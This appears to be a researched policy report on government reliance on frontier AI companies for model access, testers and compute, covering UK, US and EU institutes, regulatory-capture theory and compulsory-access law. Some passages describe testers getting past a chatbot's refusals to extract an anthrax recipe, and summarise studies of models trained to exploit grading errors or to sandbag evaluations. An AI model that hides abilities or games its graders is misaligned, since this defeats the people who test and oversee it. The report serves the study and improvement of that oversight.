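# Proposals to reduce government dependence on AI industry expertise

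## Why governments rely on AI companies to understand AI

Governments that want to regulate, buy or defend against advanced AI need to know what it can do, and a few companies hold most of that knowledge. These companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They decide who may examine a model before release, employ many of the people who know how to examine one, and own or rent the computers it runs on. Proposals to reduce government dependence on their expertise try to change one or more of these conditions.

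AI companies know things about their systems that governments need and cannot find out alone, a condition economists call information asymmetry. Some asymmetry is normal in regulation, since a car maker also knows more about its cars than the state does. But the US road-safety agency, as ABC News notes in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), can put crash-test dummies in a car, run it into a wall, publish the data and set standards from it. AI testers usually have much less access. Before release, an outsider can test a frontier model only if the company provides it. After release, customers of most such models get only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. The developer decides whether to give outside testers white-box access, which also lets them inspect and alter the model's internal parameters.

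### What a government needs to know

Testing what a new model can do, such as whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a company's network, takes elicitation, the skilled work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, a model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to find the best one. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that it was tested poorly. The developer's staff have an advantage because they have worked with the model throughout its development, whereas outsiders have only days or weeks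 to learn how to test it well.

A government also needs to know how well a model's safeguards hold. These are the training and filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests, and experts test them by trying to get past them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) recounts how a reporter watched four British government experts do this in May 2026. They asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards is a separate task, and it is much easier to do well with a version that does not refuse. For a closed model, only the developer can readily supply that version. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that developers frequently give its testers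 models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Outsiders have the most trouble learning what happens inside a company before it releases a model: how it trained the model, what its own tests found, and whether staff already use something more powerful. Testing the finished product reveals little of this. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that developers often do not disclose where their training data came from, and that outsiders without white-box access have few ways to find out. They also found no method for verifying whether someone is training a large model at all. Competition makes companies more secretive. According to IFP, briefings to US policymakers are infrequent and tend to be high-level and sanitised.

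However, AI companies share some of the government's ignorance. Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the technical state of the art, and found rules that depended on tools nobody had built yet. For many risks, no test existed. Testing has advanced in the more than two years since their survey, but the companies still seem to lack some of the same knowledge. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, told The New York Times that when he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, the pace of development "was surprising even to them". A government with complete access to a company's files would still face the company's own uncertainty.

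### The bodies that do the judging

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It is best known for testing models before companies release them, and it also briefs ministers and works with the security agencies. According to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute cannot compel companies to do anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on their goodwill and says that changing this would require legislation.

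Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last duty is awkward for a body that tests the same companies' products. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, explains that no one in the federal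 government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to it. Its staff now report informally to a White House office.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to models, and it can fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover for refusing (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Stan puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission vice-president gave a slightly higher figure, saying that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Much of the rest of the office works on other areas, including robotics, health and the adoption of AI by European business.

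UK AISI is by far the best resourced of the three for testing. In July 2026, Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, so CAISI probably has around thirty. In November 2026, ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The ratios differ mostly because they count CAISI's money differently. Its regular appropriation is $10 million, and the other $5 million is one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, or roughly $88 million. The EU AI Office's funding is harder to compare. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares €46.5 million for the whole office with the £100 million UK AISI started with, but neither figure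 is an annual testing budget.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. That is about ten thousand times what the British institute receives in a year, though the comparison is loose because a valuation reflects expected future profits, not money available to spend. It may be more useful to compare government budgets with the cost of the work. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The president's 2027 budget request for CAISI is $27 million. The US government could clearly afford the full amount, which IFP calculates would buy one F-35 fighter jet. But money may not be enough, because governments also lack some things they cannot buy.

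### Access, people and computing power

Governments lack three separate things, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Governments rely on AI companies partly because the companies control access to their models and internal information. Companies now provide this access through voluntary agreements, under which they choose what testers see and when. Access can be uneven even within one government. IFP notes that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual capacity for cyberattacks, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it. In Britain, the terms of access are unclear to outsiders. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their top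 models. Both could be true if companies share their safety practices but not their training methods.

The exception is open-weight models, which governments can test without anyone's permission because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But on the AI Security Institute's tests of cyber capability, GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed only about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open models can therefore help governments prepare defences against models that will soon be widely available, but it is of little use for judging a closed model before its release.

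Governments also rely on AI companies for skilled people, whom the companies train. The British institute's chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff there and at CAISI have also worked for leading developers. The scarce skills are elicitation and the judgment to tell a real result from an artefact of the test. Civil servants can learn these skills, but the natural way to do so is by working with frontier models, and the companies have the most of those.

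Computing power is the third shortage, and the one non-specialists most easily overlook. A closed model normally runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, so the company supplies the computing power for a government's tests along with the model. Many models do better when they can make more attempts or work for longer. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests may therefore understate a model's cyber risk, and that anyone reading a risk estimate should consider the computing budget behind it. It said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The institute has priority access to the UK's public supercomputing programme, which is worth more than £1.5 billion. IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI sets computing costs at only 8% of the sum for staff and overheads,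 which looks low if UK AISI's warning is correct.

The three shortages differ between institutions. The EU AI Office has legal access to models but only a small evaluation unit. UK AISI has staff and computing power but no legal right of access. CAISI has some well-regarded specialists but little money and no powers. An office needs both access and expertise, because legal access is of little use if it cannot elicit what a model can do, and an excellent team without access has to wait for the model's release.

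### The case for relying on the companies

Much of this dependence is sensible. Developers know their systems best. They watched the model during training, hold the records of earlier versions that went wrong, and can produce the version without safeguards that testers need. Only developers can repair a closed model, so a government that finds a flaw in its safeguards has to tell the company. A company on good terms with the testers may respond faster than one preparing for litigation.

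The British record supports this argument. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Transformer reported that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses the institute had found. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team that simulates attacks, told The New York Times that the companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. His team had recently gotten hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

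Voluntary arrangements were also quick. UK AISI was testing models well before the EU AI Office could demand them, and in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US with access to Mythos for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. NIST says its own agreements allow testing in classified environments and leave room to respond as the technology changes. Because a statute has to define in advance what a company must hand over, it can leave out things that a cooperative company might volunteer.

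The same company documents that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none from CAISI, which also has voluntary agreements. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but the difference suggests that voluntary cooperation produces results mainly where the government already has the staff to use it. The evidence of success also comes largely from UK AISI, its parent department and the companies, and it covers only the weaknesses that testers had the chance to find. Outsiders cannot count those that testers never got to look for. Cooperation can also lapse, as it did in autumn 2026, when UK AISI lost access to new models for 17 days. The case for cooperation is strong as an account of what has worked so far, but weaker as a reason to rely on it alone.

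Six remedies have attracted most of the attention. Laws can require companies to share information and give government testers access to their models. Special pay authority, the legal power to pay certain public employees more than the normal scale allows, can help agencies compete for specialists. Cooling-off periods restrict the jobs officials may take, or their lobbying of former colleagues, for a time after they leave office. These periods are meant to limit regulatory capture, in which public decisions come to serve the regulated industry through pressure, careers or reliance on its information. Public compute, large-scale computing power that a government owns or funds for public purposes, would let testers and researchers work without using a company's machines. Governments could also build expertise by training their own models. Finally, they could rely on third-party evaluators,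 organisations that are neither the developer nor the government, particularly universities and nonprofits.

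## How reliance on company information biases decisions, and how to test a remedy

A regulator that depends on a company for information can end up favouring the company even without bribes or threats. Officials who cannot find out for themselves how dangerous a product is must rely on what the company tells them, and the company has a stake in their decision. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in other industries for decades, and their work offers a way to compare the remedies proposed for AI.

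### Bribery, pressure and ignorance

The Chicago economist George Stigler set out an early theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The legal scholar Coglianese explains that, in Stigler's account, established firms want rules that keep competitors out, and welcome price controls if they can influence whoever sets the prices. Firms tend to get their way because a few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration or approval rules for AI could similarly favour the largest developers over smaller ones.

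Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made information central to the theory of regulatory capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature pays a firm without knowing whether the firm's costs are high or low. It has to pay enough to cover high costs, so a low-cost firm keeps the difference as profit. An agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low, which it can hide but cannot forge. The firm will therefore offer the agency something worth up to the profit at stake to keep quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, or by changing the contract so that the firm gains less from the agency's silence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, class this as a theory of implicit bribery.

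The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model hides information it has, but governments that test AI systems more often lack the information or cannot make sense of it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how receiving too much information can leave regulators unable to make sense of it. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a company that may later challenge the rule in court has good reason to put every possible objection on the record. Wagner blames Congress and the courts for failing to require any filtering, which leaves participants with an incentive to supply too much information. An agency with few specialists can then spend most of its time working through industry's submissions.

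von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, uses "information capture" more broadly. It covers companies that overwhelm a regulator with complex material and companies that hand over only the evidence that suits them. A regulator needs skilled staff to deal with either tactic, since someone has to find the important page in a large file or notice that it is missing.

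Capture can also work through sympathy. Regulators may see industry staff as members of their own group, defer to their status, or feel loyal to people they meet every week. Engstrom (2013) describes this "cultural" capture as an industry persuading regulators to share its way of thinking. Better measurements might not prevent this, and they would not remove the incentive of a future job in the industry. But regulators who cannot independently check a claim are probably easier to persuade.

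### McCarty's argument

In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, the Princeton political scientist McCarty (2014) explains how an industry can get the decisions it wants from an honest agency that nobody has pressured. His example is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when American reformers tried to strengthen financial regulators but left the basic structure of the sector alone. He developed the argument in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017).

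In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm's activities. The firm knows far more than anyone else about what different rules would do. The agency finds it very hard to build its own expertise and can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.

Suppose the agency wants a stricter rule than the one the firm follows. It understands the firm's practice fairly well from watching it, but it can only guess at the effects of an alternative. A stricter rule might fail to reduce the danger or cause a new one. In a more complex field, the guess is riskier, so the agency has more reason to stay close to what the firm already does. This is the intuition behind McCarty's main result that outcomes move towards those the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex.

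A firm also puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it expects the agency to use whatever it learns to impose rules the firm dislikes. The agency then has less to learn from. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book that contains McCarty's chapter, Wallach notes that a legislature may therefore prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry. The firm collects what Wallach calls "expertise rents", the gains from knowing more than its regulator.

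Frontier AI resembles this model in important ways. The leading developers write their own safety policies and run their own tests, and government testers learn partly by working with them. If McCarty is right, developers might share less with a government that threatened them with strict rules before it had any expertise of its own.

McCarty thinks regulation tilted towards industry may sometimes serve the public better than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated, as Moss and Carpenter explain in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. They add that the right remedy depends on whether regulators are colluding or merely ignorant. If officials are hiding what they know in exchange for favours, dividing oversight among several agencies can help, because the firm then has to win over all of them. If officials do not understand the industry, the same reform may spread scarce expertise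 more thinly and make each agency more dependent on insiders. McCarty proposes giving key officials training and career paths that depend less on the industry.

Wallach doubts two assumptions in McCarty's model: that a regulator can obtain accurate knowledge if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second seems especially doubtful for AI, because progress has surprised the developers too. When the firm is also guessing, following its lead is less attractive than in the model. Complexity also does not always defeat a regulator. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation produces overcomes the problem.

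### A worked example

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which McCarty cites, shows how much a regulator can learn from an adviser with a stake in the decision. Suppose a regulator must choose how strictly to control a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (no release). The right strictness depends on how dangerous the model is. The company knows the right number, but the regulator knows only that every number from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be right. The company always wants the rule to be 0.1 lower than it should be. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen strictness and the one it prefers.

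With no advice, the regulator can do no better than choose 0.5. Its expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the regulator believed any exact number the company gave it, the company would understate the right strictness by 0.1. If the regulator expected this and added 0.1 back, the company would understate by more. The regulator therefore disregards exact numbers. But the company can credibly give a range, either "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". The regulator then chooses the middle of that range, which is 0.35 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

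The company has no reason to lie only if the dividing line is at 0.7. When the right strictness is exactly 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it does not care which statement the regulator hears. It prefers 0.35 when the right strictness is below 0.7 and 0.85 when it is above, so telling the truth suits it in both cases. The company could credibly distinguish three ranges only if the strictness it wanted were less than 1/12 (about 0.083) below the right level.

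The regulator's expected squared error with this advice is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. Even biased advice removes more than half of the original error, which supports the case for talking to companies. The regulator's decisions are imprecise, because it treats a model that needs a strictness of 0.05 the same as one that needs 0.65. They are not too lenient overall, because their average is still 0.5.

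The bias appears when the regulator stops trying to interpret the company's vague advice and lets the company decide. The rule is then always about 0.1 too lenient, but the squared error is only about 0.01, a third of the error when the regulator listens to the advice and chooses the rule itself. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein proved more generally that someone who knows little does better to hand a decision to a biased expert than to ask for advice, provided their aims are not too far apart. In this example, delegating remains better until the gap between the company's aim and the regulator's reaches about 0.3. An ignorant regulator can therefore have a good reason to defer, which is close to McCarty's conclusion.

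Squared error treats a rule that is slightly too lenient as a small mistake, but that mistake may not be small if the harm is catastrophic. According to von Knebel, Boeing lobbied for decades for the right to certify its own aircraft, and self-certification contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because critical safety problems went undetected.

Suppose the regulator now tries to measure the danger itself. With probability *p* it succeeds and chooses exactly the right strictness. Otherwise it uses the company's vague advice. The company has no reason to change that advice, since it matters only when the measurement fails. The expected squared error is therefore (1 − *p*) × 0.031.

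A successful measurement requires access to the model, skilled testers and computing power. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and *p* is the product of the three scores.

| The regulator's position | Chance of measuring (*p*) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No advice and no measurement | 0 | 0.083 |
| Company advice only | 0 | 0.031 |
| Advice, with all three inputs at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.027 |
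| One input raised to 1 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Two inputs raised to 1 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| All three inputs raised to 1 | 1 | 0 |

A government that perfects one input gains little if the other two stay at 0.5. Perfecting the second input removes twice as much error as perfecting the first, and perfecting the third removes twice as much again, so a reform can look like a failure because it came first. If any score falls to zero, the regulator is back to relying on advice, however good the rest of its operation is.

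These results depend on the assumption that the scores should be multiplied. Suppose instead that any one input were enough, so that the regulator failed only if all three inputs failed, each independently of the others. With each at 0.5, the regulator would succeed 87.5% of the time and its error would be about 0.004. Perfecting any one input would then reduce the error to zero, so a government could choose the cheapest. The truth probably lies between these extremes. Computing power can replace some skill, for example when testers use software to try thousands of prompts. But neither can replace access to a closed model that the company has not released.

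### When companies have to prove what they say

The company in Crawford and Sobel's model can say anything without consequence. A law can change this by requiring evidence and punishing false statements. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed why companies might reveal much more under such rules than they do when giving advice.

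They considered sellers who can stay silent about their products but cannot lie. The seller with the best product discloses its quality, because buyers would otherwise group it with worse ones. Buyers then know that a silent seller does not have the best product, so the seller with the second-best product also gains by disclosing. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, until only the one with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

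The same logic applies to the regulator. Suppose the company can either prove the right strictness or stay silent, and the regulator responds to silence by setting strictness at 1. If the right strictness is 0.4 and the company wants 0.3, proving it leaves the company 0.1 above what it wants, while staying silent leaves it 0.7 above. The company prefers to provide the proof whenever the right strictness is below 1, so the regulator's error falls to zero even though it measures nothing itself.

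However, for this to work, the regulator must know that the company has the evidence and must be able to impose a strict rule if the company withholds it. A company might also avoid running a test whose result it would have to disclose, or run many tests and submit only the most flattering result. And someone in government must be able to tell whether the evidence proves what the company claims.

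A reviewer's standards also affect the evidence a company produces. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2025) models an outside party that supplies evidence to a decision-maker who may approve its request. The outsider makes the evidence just good enough to win approval, so a demanding agency can get better evidence than a political leader who is easier to satisfy. This seems to contradict McCarty's model, in which a firm does less when the agency's aims differ from its own. The results probably differ because a company that needs approval to sell its product has to satisfy a demanding reviewer, while one that volunteers information can offer less.

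Penalties also make a modest ability to measure much more valuable. The earlier regulator, which can measure the danger one time in eight, could accept the company's exact number unless its own measurement contradicts it, and fine the company whenever it catches a false statement. An understatement would succeed seven times for every time it was caught, so the fine must exceed seven times what the company gains from a successful lie. That threshold falls to three times the gain if the regulator can measure one time in four, and to the gain itself if it can measure half the time, but no fine is large enough if it can never measure. With a large enough fine, the company always tells the truth, and the regulator makes no error even in the cases it cannot measure.

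This result assumes that the company knows the truth and that the regulator can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Both assumptions are harder to meet with AI than with, say, a factory's emissions. Still, the result suggests that a government can keep companies honest without matching their expertise. It needs enough expertise to make lying risky and a legal duty that makes false answers punishable.

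### The evidence of capture in AI policy

The models show how dependence could distort decisions, but they don't measure how often it does. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

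Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13. Ten experts described influence over academics, and nine described information management, the channel closest to the one in the models above. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

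These counts reflect what a small group of specialists had noticed or feared, so they do not measure how often any of these channels changed a decision. An expert who sees a weak rule follow a company's lobbying may infer that the lobbying caused it, when officials might have preferred the weak rule anyway.

Carpenter and Moss had criticised this kind of inference ten years earlier. They argued that people often allege capture on thin evidence, usually because an industry benefited from a decision or had a motive to seek it. They propose a stricter standard, under which anyone who alleges capture should:

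- set out an account of the public interest that others could challenge
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted intentionally to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Some famous cases do not meet this standard. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers saw this as a favour to existing broadcasters. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker found from the record that radio engineers and manufacturers also opposed the expansion, while some broadcasters were among its strongest supporters.

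An example from AI policy shows how hard this standard is to meet. Von Knebel recounts that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". This is reasonable evidence that companies wanted the change and pushed for it. To establish capture, a critic would also have to argue that the red lines served the public interest and show that the group removed them because of industry pressure rather than disagreement among the other members.

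Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, prefers a lower standard, under which observers should presume capture when an agency consistently adopts what industry proposes. That rule would catch more real cases, but it would also lead observers to presume capture when an agency followed industry because industry was right, or because, as in McCarty's model, the agency had no better information. Carpenter and Moss's standard is better for accusing an agency of capture, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy, because an agency can make poor decisions out of ignorance even if no company intended it to.

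Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would. Suppose a rule would bring benefits worth 10 at a cost of 4. If industry influence cuts the benefits by 3, the public is still better off by 3, but if it cuts them by 7, the public is worse off by 1. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. If so, evidence that AI companies influence their regulators is usually a reason to strengthen the regulators rather than abolish them.

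### Four questions about a remedy

Dependence is easier to establish than capture. Finding out who supplies a government's access, testers and computing power does not require proof of anyone's intentions. Four questions are therefore enough to compare the remedies:

1. Which missing input does the remedy supply: access, skilled people or computing power?
2. Who supplies that input afterwards?
3. Can that supplier withdraw it or shape it?
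4. Can the government then contradict a company using evidence of its own?

The supplier's identity matters because a government can reduce its reliance on AI companies by turning to another supplier, such as a cloud provider or a university laboratory, whose interests may differ from the public's in other ways. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can deepen dependence if the agency does not build its own knowledge while the outside experts are there.

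A supplier can also influence the result without withdrawing anything, for example by offering testers a week instead of a month, or an earlier version of the model. The fourth question covers the purpose of the effort. A government that can show that a company's safety claim is false has less reason to defer to the company, and can credibly threaten to penalize false statements.

The voluntary testing agreements that governments already use do only moderately well on these questions. Skilled testers can use the access these agreements give them to contradict a company, but the company can still limit or withdraw that access.

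## Laws that compel access to models

When companies share models voluntarily, they also decide which models the government tests. Suppose companies build ten new models in a year, and two have a dangerous flaw that testers would find. If the companies submit eight models picked at random, each flawed model has an 80% chance of being tested. If they suspect the two flawed models and hold them back, the testers find neither flaw. The government tests 80% of new models in both cases, so someone who knew only that figure could not tell them apart. Nobody has shown that the leading developers hide their worst models, but a government that can choose which models to test does not have to rely on the companies' selection.

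A law that compels access has to specify when the government may demand it, what the company must provide and in what technical form, who does the testing, and what happens after a refusal or a bad test result. Leaving any of these out can make the power useless. For example, if the law doesn't specify the technical form, a company can comply by giving testers the same chat window its customers use.

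### What each level of access reveals

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testers who can only send prompts can try a tiny share of the possible inputs, and when they find bad behaviour they cannot see what caused it. If they can also read the model's parameters, they can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, which is much faster than trial and error. They can also search the model for knowledge that does not appear in its answers, or train it a little further to see whether that knowledge comes out. Casper and colleagues also wanted testers to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the company's records of how it built and tested the model.

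*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access, including an intermediate "grey-box" level. The defence think tank RUSI published the report with Google's support. It concerns private and academic testers, but the levels mean the same for a government.

| Level | What testers receive | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
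| Black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Basic checks and a search for weaknesses in the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, the ability to train the model further, and fuller documentation | A better measure of the most the model can do |
| White-box | Parameters, internal activity, training data and the company's own test results | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

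With black-box access, one successful prompt is enough to prove that a safeguard fails. Unsuccessful prompts are much weaker evidence that a safeguard holds or that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a better prompt might have succeeded. Regulators usually need to establish that safeguards hold or that dangerous abilities are absent before they can approve anything.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much access to a model's parameters and training data helps auditors. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that graded its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the parameters and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not. The result is suggestive rather than conclusive because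 only four teams took part, and it does not separate the value of the parameters from the value of the data.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained models to underperform, and another tried to detect them. Black-box methods failed against models that imitated a weaker model well. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising but still unreliable. Further training worked best at bringing out the hidden ability, sometimes after a single correct example. But it also improved some honest models, so improvement alone could not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

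These results suggest that legislators should focus on whether a law lets testers train the model further and read the company's records, more than on whether it uses the words "white-box". Testers can do both without the government taking a copy of the model. A law also has to define what counts as the model. A test of the bare model may miss what it can do as an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out.

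### How the EU's powers work

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the most detailed powers to compel access to models. These powers cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative within it.

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The Commission therefore does not need to find large models itself, as long as developers count these operations honestly.

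Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act requires companies to keep, and any other information necessary to judge whether they are complying. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of each request, and warn the company that it can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Companies face no such penalty for false statements in voluntary briefings.

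Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may use its own staff or appoint outside experts. It can ask for access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is probably broad enough to include the model's parameters, but the article does not mention them, so a company could contest a request for them.

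Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must normally talk to the company first. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for refusing access and for breaking the substantive rules. For a large developer, 3% is about eleven days' sales, so a company might prefer to pay if it expected a test to delay its launch by a month or expose a flaw that would cost more than the fine to fix. The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat, and Article 93 does not clearly require a completed evaluation first. The Commission could therefore argue that it may restrict a model whose developer refuses to let anyone test it,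 and few companies would refuse if they believed this.

No published case seems to have tested these powers since they became enforceable in August. They also have two large gaps. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission's right to test is weakest in the months before release, when a test would be most useful. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

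A voluntary code of practice fills part of the first gap. Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. The developer will usually propose the first definition.

The AI Office's small evaluation unit can probably examine only a few models closely each year. That is a serious limit, but its powers can still influence developers whose models it doesn't examine, just as the possibility of a tax audit affects people who are never audited. This works only if the examinations are good enough to catch false claims, so the office would do better to test two models thoroughly than ten superficially. The power to appoint outside experts also helps, though many people with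 the right skills have worked for the developers or hope to.

China shows that compulsory testing before release can be done on a large scale. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies offering the public services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment, and to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Much of the testing concerns political content, which is easier to check by asking a model questions than whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The Chinese system is therefore stronger evidence that a state can compel testing than that the tests reveal the most important dangers.

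### Power without a procedure in the United States

The United States relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. In May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier agreements that it had renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, giving CAISI weapons expertise that it could not maintain itself. But it is hard to judge coverage from the number of evaluations without also knowing which models CAISI requested and did not get.

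In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to a lawmaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the order mainly directed the Treasury, Homeland Security and War departments to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most advanced models. The administration finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not published it. It was still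 unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

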